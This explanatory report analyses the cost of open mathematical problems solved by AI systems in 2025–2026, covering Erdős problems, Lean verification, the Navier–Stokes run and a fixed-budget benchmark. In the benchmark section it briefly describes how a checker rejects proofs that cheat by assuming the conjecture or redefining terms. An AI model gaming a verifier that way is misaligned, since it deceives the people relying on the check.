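# How the cost of AI-solved scientific problems is changing, and whether AI could take on problems nobody can yet state

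## What does it mean to forecast the cost of a solved scientific problem?

An open problem is a stated question that nobody has publicly answered. In 2026 AI systems began to solve many open problems, most of them in mathematics, at reported costs of a few hundred to several million dollars each. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points in the plane. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the result as the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, which came from about 4,000 attempted problems according to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). By December djbinder was calling the leading systems superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems,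 in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026).

To forecast what such solutions will cost, one has to know what the money buys, and who decides that a solution is a solution.

### An open problem, and how a language model works on it

Erdős posed thousands of questions, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects on a website. In September 2026 the site held 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI. Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of n different whole numbers in which no two selections add up to the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, as do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. The problem is to find how small the largest number can be. Erdős conjectured that it is always at least some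 fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, however large n is. The powers of two give a fraction of one half, and the best human construction lowered it to about 0.22, but nobody could show whether it could keep falling towards zero. In 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes if n is large enough.

A problem listed as "open" may already have a solution in the literature. Liu gives the example of Erdős problem 397, which turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. If such a solution is in a model's training data, the model may be reproducing it when it appears to have found a new one. Researchers call this contamination.

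A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers charge for each token a model reads or writes. If the price were $20 per million tokens written, an attempt that produced ten million tokens would cost $200, plus a charge for what the model read. The computation used to process these tokens is called inference compute, which is separate from the computation used to train the model. The reported cost of a solution normally covers inference compute but not training.

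On its own, a model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. Liu describes a loop in which the model requests an action, such as a literature search or a run of a computer program, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. An attempt is one run of this loop on one problem, under a set budget. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models a command line, a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, and let each work on 68 open problems for up to 72 hours apiece or until its budget ran out. For another collection of open problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) sets a limit of one million output tokens and four attempts per problem.

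Checking proposed answers adds to the cost. A verifier is any procedure for checking whether an answer is right, and a human expert can fill the role. Ernest Ryu, a former mathematics professor who now works at OpenAI, settled a 42-year-old question in optimisation theory with ChatGPT in twelve hours over three evenings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Ryu caught the model's errors and steered it towards promising directions. The cost of the solution includes his time, which is not part of the bill for tokens.

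### What Lean checks, and what it leaves to people

Most answers to open mathematical problems are proofs, and checking a written proof takes experts a lot of work. Lean is a programming language that moves much of this work to a computer. The author writes both the statement and the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems. Epoch AI concedes that Lean surely contains bugs, but expects that it will very rarely accept an invalid proof.

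The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem's statement means. Lean's kernel determines whether the proof is valid, but a person still has to decide whether the code expresses what the mathematician wanted to know. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that anyone can write a complicated formula and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis", and a proof of that formula may have nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis.

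Such mismatches do occur, mostly without intent to deceive. Erdős himself left a key hypothesis out of problem 124, so the problem as written followed from a known result. The AI system Aristotle found and formalised this easy version within hours, according to a comment by the mathematician Terence Tao quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. Problem 728 was vaguely worded, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the first AI proof settled one reading of it while nobody was sure that Erdős had meant that one. The website Left to Solve, which reported 2,616 solved problems within days of its launch in November 2026, has a separate category for valid proofs of wrongly stated problems, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. To guard against mismatches, Bloom read every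 statement that his and Adamczewski's software had translated into Lean, and a checking program compared each submitted theorem with a trusted copy.

The Lean code can also differ from the paper that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 with a false proof, which factored the polynomial wrongly, and asked it to write that proof in Lean. The chatbot returned a Lean proof with the right factors, which passed the check even though the written proof was still wrong. Bastounis and colleagues found subtler discrepancies between OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and the Lean code that came with it. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, only that the code doesn't show that it is right.

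In a count of solved problems, the more serious error is a formal statement that doesn't match the question. A valid proof of the wrong statement adds to the spending but shouldn't be counted as a solution.

### Two meanings of "cost"

Cost per solved problem is the spending on all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of valid solutions. It can differ greatly from the cost of the successful run, which is the spending on the one attempt that found the solution.

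Suppose that a laboratory makes one attempt on each of 100 open problems, with a limit of $100 per attempt. Ninety-five attempts use up their budget and fail, for $9,500. Five succeed at $40 each, for $200. The cost of a successful run is $40; the cost per solved problem is $9,700 divided by five, or $1,940. If one of the five proofs then turns out to answer a misstated question, the divisor drops to four and the figure rises to $2,425, although nobody has spent another cent. (In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, the successful runs cost $218 and $247, against an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution.)

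The choice of problems affects the cost as much as the failures do. If an expert picks the 20 that look most promising from the same 100 problems, and these include the five solvable ones, the failures cost $1,500 and the successes still cost $200, so each solved problem costs $340. The cost per solved problem has fallen by more than four-fifths, though the model and its price per token are unchanged. Two published costs are therefore comparable only if one knows which problems each group attempted, and groups often leave this out. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not."

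Four of the five models in their test solved nothing, so they have no cost per solved problem. We can say how much was spent on them, but dividing that amount by zero solutions doesn't give a price, not even a very high one.

### Three forecasts that often pass for one

People who say that AI will make scientific problems cheaper to solve may mean that the same problem will cost less next year. To test this, one compares the cost of solving the same problem across model generations, meaning a developer's strongest model and the one that replaces it. This comparison works poorly for open problems, because once someone publishes a solution, it can enter the training data of the next generation, which may then recall the answer cheaply. Adamczewski and Bloom propose dropping any problem that was solved before a model's training data end. This remedy is sound, but it removes many of the problems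 for which an earlier price exists. Measurements of falling prices therefore come mostly from ordinary test questions, and applying them to open problems requires further argument.

A different forecast is that harder problems will come within reach. To measure this, one fixes the list of problems and the budget, then counts how many problems each model solves. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, the newest model solved two of 68 and the older ones solved none, which shows a change in the success rate but gives little evidence about price. The budget has to stay fixed because spending more on the same model can also solve a problem. After OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown said that the company had not spent much on each problem and could use much more inference compute. He added that it had tried other major problems without success. Both remarks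 are reported in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi.

The average cost of a solved problem can rise even as individual problems get cheaper to solve, because newer models may also solve harder, more expensive ones. Suppose this year's model solves five problems in successful runs of $40 each. Next year's model solves the same five at $10 each, and also a sixth, much harder one, at $5,000. Every problem has become cheaper or newly solvable, but the average cost of a successful run has risen from $40 to about $840.

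Another claim is that AI will take on new kinds of problem: experimental science, building a theory, or problem-posing, which means finding and stating a new question. Liu divides mathematical research into discovery, problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application, and says that the systems in his notes target problem solving and verification. Adamczewski and Bloom likewise say that their results measure the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that in his work, discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. If Litt's experience is common, cheaper proofs could leave much of the cost of research unchanged.

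### Why mathematics supplies most of the evidence

Mathematical problems are clearly stated, and their answers can be checked. In an interview reported by The Decoder, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gives these as reasons for using mathematics as a yardstick. An attempt at a problem also needs no laboratory, reagents or patients, so its direct cost is almost entirely inference compute, which is easy to measure.

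The same features help models improve. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* explains that models can learn from their mistakes in mathematics because answers are right or wrong. Training therefore works unusually well in the field where costs are easiest to measure, and a trend found there may be too optimistic for other fields. Bubeck also claims that nobody argues about whether a result is correct, which is too strong even for mathematics. Liu notes that about half of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts were unverified at release; within days, three had to be withdrawn over a sign error and fourteen needed revision.

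### Problems sorted by what it takes to check an answer

Computers can cheaply check proposed solutions to some problems. A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square table of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can check a proposed table almost at once, but for more than twenty years nobody could find one with 668 rows. In August 2026 three researchers, working with Anthropic's model Claude, announced that they had one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* is a collection of open problems of this type, each with a program that checks proposed solutions. These programs can confirm that an object works, but they cannot show that no such object exists, and Epoch AI estimates that between 10 and 40 per cent of the problems in its collection have no solution of the required form. A proof of a conjecture stated in Lean can also be checked cheaply, but someone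 must first turn the proof into code, which can be a large task. OpenAI's written proof on Erdős's distance conjecture took 18 pages, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

Other problems are clearly stated, but their answers take a lot of work to check. In the second round of First Proof, a test built on unpublished results from mathematicians' own research, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three assigned to each, and the organisers would have to repeat the effort for every new system. OpenAI says that one of its models has proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a committee of five physicists is holding it back until they are convinced it is correct. Outside mathematics, checking an answer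 often requires an experiment, which may cost more than the idea it tests.

The remaining problems are unformulated: nobody can yet state them, because people haven't paid attention to them or lack the necessary concepts, data or mental capacity. Every cost figure now cited comes from a list of questions that people had already written down, and divides the total cost of the attempts by the number of solutions. No such list exists for unformulated problems, so their cost per solution can't yet be calculated.

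## What have the open problems solved by AI cost so far?

Developers have given a cost for only a few of the problems their systems have solved, and they have measured it in different ways. One figure is a token count multiplied by a list price, another is an executive's rough estimate, and a third is a number of hours. Readers need to know how each solution was found to understand what its figure covers.

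### Erdős problems, October 2025 to May 2026

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a manager at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom replied that he lists a problem as open when he himself knows of no solution. GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts. The episode adds no solved problem to the record, but it is an example of literature search, which Tao thinks is the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

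In December Google DeepMind reported that its agent Aletheia, which runs on the model Gemini Deep Think, had solved four Erdős problems on its own. One was problem 1051, which Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980. Aletheia proved that if a sequence of whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on grows fast enough, the sum of all the fractions 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) is irrational. Checkers reached a verdict on 200 candidate solutions from the same search and found only 13 of them (6.5 per cent) "meaningfully correct", according to *LeanMarathon* (2026), so they had to judge about fifteen candidates for each usable one. Turning a finished proof into code also takes work. The paper on problem 1051 became 8,513 lines of Lean, and Aristotle, the commercial system that the LeanMarathon team tried for comparison, failed at the task after tens of hours.

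A month later people outside the large laboratories were getting proofs as well. Storyboard18's *OpenAI’s latest model shows breakthroughs in solving longstanding math problems* (2026) describes a software engineer and startup founder who gave OpenAI's newest model an unresolved problem. The model reasoned for a long time and returned a solution, which proof-checking software later confirmed. GPT-5.2 Pro produced the January proofs, and Aristotle translated several of them into Lean. People only chose the problems, wrote the prompts and passed the answers on for checking. Liu notes that these are generally regarded as among the easier open problems, and that problem 728 was solved with known methods. Nobody appears to have published what these runs cost.

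The disproof of Erdős's distance conjecture in May was a much bigger result. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and Erdős believed that the number grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model on a collection of Erdős problems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. By August, OpenAI had listed five follow-up papers, including one in which Bloom and three colleagues show that the well-known sum-product conjecture is also false for real numbers. The cost of the disproof does not seem to be public. If a figure is published, its meaning will depend on whether it covers the single run or the whole collection.

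In the same month, Google DeepMind reportedly solved nine more Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. If so, this is the earliest batch with a price, though it is again unclear whether that figure is the cost of a successful run or each problem's share of everything DeepMind spent.

### Ten results for about $2,000

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released a month later. OpenAI says nobody had made progress on the main question in any of the ten for at least a decade. One result is a proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which concerns convex bodies (solids without dents or holes) whose centre of mass is the only interior point with whole-number coordinates. The proof determines the largest volume such a body can have in any number of dimensions.

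OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the tokens "needed to find solutions" would cost roughly $2,000 at Sol API rates. That averages about $200 for each of the ten results. API rates are the prices per token that OpenAI charges software developers, and Sol is GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. OpenAI calculated the $2,000 by multiplying the number of tokens one model used by the price of another. The figure appears to cover only the search for the arguments. OpenAI's staff then wrote the manuscripts with the model, and the model produced the Lean proofs, but the announcement gives no cost for either step. thezvi adds that a full account would include the failed attempts and some of the cost of developing Astra.

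Henry Yuen's reaction, quoted by thezvi, suggests what the $200 bought and what it left undone. Yuen works on games in which two players who share quantum entanglement but cannot communicate must give matching answers. If they cannot win one round for certain, their chance of winning many rounds at once should shrink quickly. In 2016 Yuen proved that it shrinks at a polynomial rate, and proving an exponential rate remained one of his favourite open problems. About a month before the announcement, he had tried GPT-5.5 on it without much progress. Astra's proof starts where his paper stopped and uses techniques from neighbouring fields to reach the exponential rate. Yuen thought he might check the calculations in an afternoon, but did not yet understand why anyone would have tried this approach.

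Older models soon reproduced some of the ten results. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had earlier disproved the Jacobian conjecture with the company's model Claude Fable 5, gave the same model the ten problems, and it solved five within 24 hours. He reported that the runs were autonomous, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and that the two models found basically the same argument only for Ehrhart's conjecture. Other users got both Sol and Fable to prove a sixth result, the existence of non-sofic groups, in an ordinary chat window. The critic Gary Marcus pointed out that OpenAI had not given its previous model the same problems and budget as a control.

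The reproductions weaken the case that Astra made these solutions possible or cheap. If Fable could already solve half the problems, part of what changed in August was that someone asked a model to solve them. But Alpöge had the advantage of knowing that these ten problems were within reach of a language model. thezvi writes that success is rarer when people try Sol or Fable on problems without that assurance. thezvi gives no cost for Alpöge's runs, so they don't show whether the older model cost more or less.

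### The Navier–Stokes run

For about ninety years mathematicians had not known whether the Navier–Stokes equations allow the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow to grow without bound within a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for an answer.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard a rumour on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. It had been training a new model since 28 August, and it set this model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Copies of the model, called agents, worked in parallel, ran code, read a stored copy of the internet and sent one another messages. OpenAI divided the agents into groups and gave different groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups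 tried to prove that smooth flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down.

The agents first succeeded on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that solutions to these equations can break down. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. The researchers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents and pass them to the others, and they switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. On 5 September, 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean.

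The agents used about 300 billion output tokens on all the problems and about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI executives told reporters that solving Navier–Stokes had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

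A rough check is possible. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which works out at $50 per million tokens. At that price the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost:

130,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $6.5 million

That is an average of 13 million tokens, or $650, for each of the 10,000 agents. The $6.5 million is an estimate. It could be too low because it leaves out the 17 hours of work in Lean and all input tokens, which may be numerous because the agents had to read the 2.7 million messages they exchanged on this problem. But OpenAI doesn't pay its own list price, so the estimate could also be too high. The internal model's list price is unknown because OpenAI has never sold it. The other 170 billion tokens, worth $8.5 million at the same rate,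 went to the remaining problems. Whether some of that belongs in the price of the solution depends on how failures are counted.

### Which Navier–Stokes problem, and whose ideas

The official statement of the prize problem has four versions, A to D. A solver can win by proving that smooth flow always stays smooth when no outside force, such as gravity, acts on the fluid (A and B), or by finding a case where it breaks down when a smooth outside force is allowed (C and D). OpenAI's agents proved both C and D. In their solution, the fluid starts at rest, a specially designed force sets it moving, and a vortex forms that shrinks and speeds up without limit while the total energy stays finite.

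Most specialists had been thinking about fluids without an outside force. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett) reports that Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago accepts that the proof answers the Clay Institute's question, but considers the most important problem, the unforced version, unsolved. In mid-September three mathematicians proved that the breakdown disappears if the force is removed, so OpenAI's method cannot be extended to that version. The mathematician Diego Córdoba disagrees that the forced version is artificial, since every fluid we know of is under some outside force. It is fair to count the forced version as a solved problem, because the proof validly answers a question that the Clay Institute had put in writing, but we cannot estimate the cost of the unforced version from the $6.5 million spent on this one.

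The answer also depended on years of human work that the figure doesn't include. Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had devised a way to build a breakdown from an infinite sequence of layers, each of them a well-behaved solution. But the total force needed to drive the layers was not smooth, and the prize requires a smooth one. Making it smooth was the one large step left. Quanta Magazine reports that both of the AI-assisted groups that attempted this step relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work.

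The other group was Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They had worked on related problems for most of a year with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and by 22 August they had a proof for the Euler equations with an outside force, which they had checked in Lean. The rumour that set OpenAI to work was about them. When Buckmaster learned of OpenAI's effort, he asked whether its model had trained on the drafts he and Alpöge had typed into Codex. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work, and that it had not accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It conceded priority to the pair on the forced Euler problem and said it would not claim the prize.

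Besides raising the question of credit, the dispute affects what the cost means. Willison suggests that a rumour of an unpublished solution may be enough to make a company spend millions on getting there first. A solver who has heard such a rumour knows which problem to try, which saves money that the first group had to risk. OpenAI's figure does not include the year that Buckmaster and Alpöge spent or the tokens they bought.

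The proof has held up so far, but it hasn't taught mathematicians much. Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean code differs from the written paper, although Anders Hansen, who led that study, believes the code does describe a solution, Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two different proofs. The written version is 166 pages long. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that extracting any human understanding from it had been very difficult, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that it needed serious rewriting. That work will take people's time, and perhaps more tokens.

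### The October release

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, which fall into 372 families, or sets of papers on related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model answered about 4,000 problems and that the company published the answers it judged significant enough. The method was far simpler than in September. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one agent given one prompt. thezvi (2026) quotes part of the prompt, an instruction to resolve the problem fully even if it was listed as open.

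OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. ChatGPT Pro is sold by subscription, so those three hours have no separate price. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) guess that they correspond to between 1 and 20 million tokens and cost between $100 and $1,000, dollar figures they call "very very rough". If a "result" is a family, the successful runs for all 372 families would have cost between about $37,000 and $372,000, which is at most 6 per cent of the estimate for Navier–Stokes alone. The average does not cover runs on problems that the model did not solve, and OpenAI did not publish the computation used on each problem.

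At least one famous result falls outside this average. The zeta function equals zero at certain points, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all the ones that matter have a real part of exactly one half. Mathematicians had never ruled out a whole strip of other values. The October release contains a 199-page proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. OpenAI says this proof did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed much more than three hours.

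The release also includes partial solutions. OpenAI claims to have completely solved about 63 per cent of the 372 problems, or around 234, and to have settled special cases of another 27 per cent. The price per result therefore isn't quite the price per solved problem, even if all the proofs are correct.

### What checking has found, and whether the model is out

About 42 per cent of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original questions. The 7/8 result was better supported than most, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the zeta function from Lean's mathematical library, and a second person had repeated the check.

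A wrong sign invalidated the central argument of one of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew a day after publication, and the other two relied on its construction, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The fourteen manuscripts that OpenAI revised needed repairs to proofs, claims and hypotheses, and one needed a corrected citation. Leech and colleagues consider such corrections normal for research at the frontier. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in and around his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

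Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), dated 29 November, still reported that about 42 per cent of the manuscripts had Lean proofs and that the model was not yet public. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the majority that no computer has checked. Readers disagree about the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

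OpenAI said in October that it was working to release the model responsibly, but gave no date. Until it releases the model, nobody outside the company can repeat the runs. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland therefore advises people to treat any claim that one agent solved a problem from one prompt as unverified. His advice also applies to the three-hour figure, since the cost is low only if a single agent did the work.

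### Larger results without a price

Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced results at least as prominent, without giving a cost for any of them. OpenAI's 1,147 pages on Yang–Mills theory became public in late November, when the committee of physicists gave in to criticism of its secrecy. In its assessments, the committee mostly checks that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. The blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* says it is untrue that the material solves half of the Millennium problem, and calls the whole announcement a publicity stunt.

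On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased Claude model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops the language, said it had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he set the direction, combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that he has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power the work took. The day he announced the proof, he and Buckmaster also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes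 result than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that some easily defined formulas cannot be calculated efficiently using only addition and multiplication. Three independent checking programs have accepted Anthropic's proof, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no public record of a full review by human mathematicians.

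### The cases side by side

The table also includes the two Erdős conjectures from Adamczewski and Bloom's test. Further attempts brought the total resolved to five, and four of the resolutions cost more than the test's standard budget of $300.

| Date | System | Problem | Human part | Checking | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten Erdős problems | Prompting | Bloom: solutions already published | None; no new solution |
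| Dec 2025 | Aletheia (Google DeepMind) | Four Erdős problems | Judging candidate solutions | Expert verdicts; Lean later for problem 1051 | None found |
| Jan 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Several minor Erdős problems | Choice of problem, prompting | Lean, through Aristotle | None found |
| May 2026 | OpenAI internal model | Erdős's distance conjecture | Choice of problem collection | Experts; Lean later | None found |
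| May 2026 | Google DeepMind | Nine Erdős problems | Unclear | Unclear | Reportedly hundreds of dollars each |
| Aug 2026 | Internal version of Astra | Ten long-open problems | Choice of problems, manuscripts | Lean | About $2,000 in total, at Sol prices |
| Sept 2026 | OpenAI internal model, about 10,000 agents | Navier–Stokes, forced version | Choice of problem, steering between groups | Lean; code differs from paper | "Millions of dollars"; about $6.5 million by estimate |
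| Sept 2026 | Newest of five models tested | Two Erdős conjectures | Choice and translation of problems | Lean | $218 and $247 |
| Oct 2026 | OpenAI internal model | 372 families of results | Choice of problems, mostly one prompt each | Lean for about 42 per cent | Three hours of ChatGPT Pro each; a guess of $100 to $1,000 |
| Nov 2026 | Unreleased Claude model | Riemann hypothesis | Direction from Alpöge | Lean | Not disclosed |
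| Nov 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic models | VP ≠ VNP | Unclear | Lean | None found |

Read as a series, the costs in the last column rise from $200 in August to $6.5 million in September, then fall to some hundreds of dollars in October. OpenAI's October announcement links the model it used to the Navier–Stokes proof, so the September and October figures probably come from versions of the same model. They differ because the problems were not equally hard and because OpenAI used thousands of agents over several days in September, but mostly a single agent for a few hours in October.

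The missing prices would also bias a trend. The Riemann hypothesis is probably the hardest problem in the table, and its proof may have been the most expensive, but the table lists no price for it, so an average of the listed prices would leave it out.

Alpöge's work on the August problems comes closest to comparing model generations on the same problem. But he used an older model after a newer one had succeeded, he knew the problems could be solved, and his runs have no published cost.

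## What does a solution cost once failures and checking are counted?

Tao (2026) complains in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that most of the public evidence on what AI can do in mathematics does not come from controlled tests. People announce successes but not failures, so others can't work out a success rate. They often leave out how many attempts they made and how much computation they used. It is also often unclear how much mathematicians helped and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that hardly anyone tests different models on the same problems, so we can't tell when AI first became able to solve them.

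The four omissions Tao identifies all tend to make a solution look cheaper than it was. The lack of comparisons doesn't have this effect, but it makes it unclear whether a low price is due to a new model or to someone finally trying the problem.

An early count of the failures comes from a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems that Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven set up in January 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that the success rates were only 1 to 2 per cent, mostly on easier problems. At that rate, each success takes 50 to 100 attempts on average. Calculating the price of a success also requires knowing what each attempt costs.

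### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom's test, FrontierMath Erdős, fixes both the list of problems and the budget in advance. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, looking for ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. Many of the Erdős problems AI had already solved were obscure, and according to Epoch AI, Bloom estimates that only three to five met this standard. His choice reflects his own tastes. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which every pair has a different sum, so one new idea about these sets might settle several problems at once.

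The 68 conjectures come from 65 problems. One problem asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7. A model in this test can only prove or disprove a given statement, so the problem appears as three conjectures, one for each possible answer. A proof of any one of them would also disprove the other two.

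Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to submit its proof in Lean. Comparator, the program that checked the proofs, is designed to withstand cheating. For example, it rejects submissions that assume the conjecture as an axiom or redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial.

Adamczewski and Bloom tested three OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1). Astra solved two of the conjectures and the other models solved none. Problem 74 is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that an infinite graph could need infinitely many colours to give joined points different colours, even if every finite piece of it needed only two after very few lines were removed. Astra showed that three colours are always enough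 if the number of lines to remove grows slowly enough with the size of the piece. Problem 126 is about how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that this number grows at least as fast as log n, and Astra's best proof shows that it grows at least as fast as the square root of n.

Astra's attempts could exceed the intended $300 budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness charged its tokens at Sol's prices, which are about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated every cost and counted only solutions that came to $300 or less at the true prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1. The correction is imperfect because Astra could see its remaining budget and might have worked differently if the figure had been right.

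### From two solutions to a price

The estimate of roughly $10,000 per solution is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate:

$300 ÷ (2/68) = $10,200

The two successful attempts cost less than $300 each, so the exact average under the intended limit is slightly lower. Other ways of counting give quite different figures.

| What is counted | Spending | Solutions | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
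| Astra's two successful runs only | $465 | 2 | $233 |
| Astra's 68 attempts, cut off at $300 | $20,265 | 2 | about $10,100 |
| Astra's 68 attempts as they really ran | about $36,300 to $38,100 | 3 | about $12,100 to $12,700 |
| All five models' attempts | up to about $102,000 | 2 | up to about $51,000 |
| All of Astra's attempts, later ones included | over $220,000 | 5 | over $44,000 |

The figure for all five models is what a buyer would have paid who didn't know in advance which model could solve anything.

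Two successes are too few to estimate the cost of a solution precisely. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for 2 successes in 68 attempts runs from 0.36 to 10.2 per cent. If the true success rate were below 0.36 per cent, the chance of two or more successes would have been less than 2.5 per cent, and if it were above 10.2 per cent, two or fewer would have been equally unlikely. At $300 per attempt, a solution would cost about $84,000 at the lowest success rate in this interval and about $2,900 at the highest.

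The calculation treats the 68 conjectures as a random sample of similar problems, although Bloom chose them by hand. Randomly drawn conjectures, which *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) uses to evaluate language models, would suit it better. Luck seems to have had little effect on the results for this list, since in repeated attempts Astra solved problem 74 six times out of six and problem 126 four times out of four. The interval therefore mainly shows how much the results could differ on another list.

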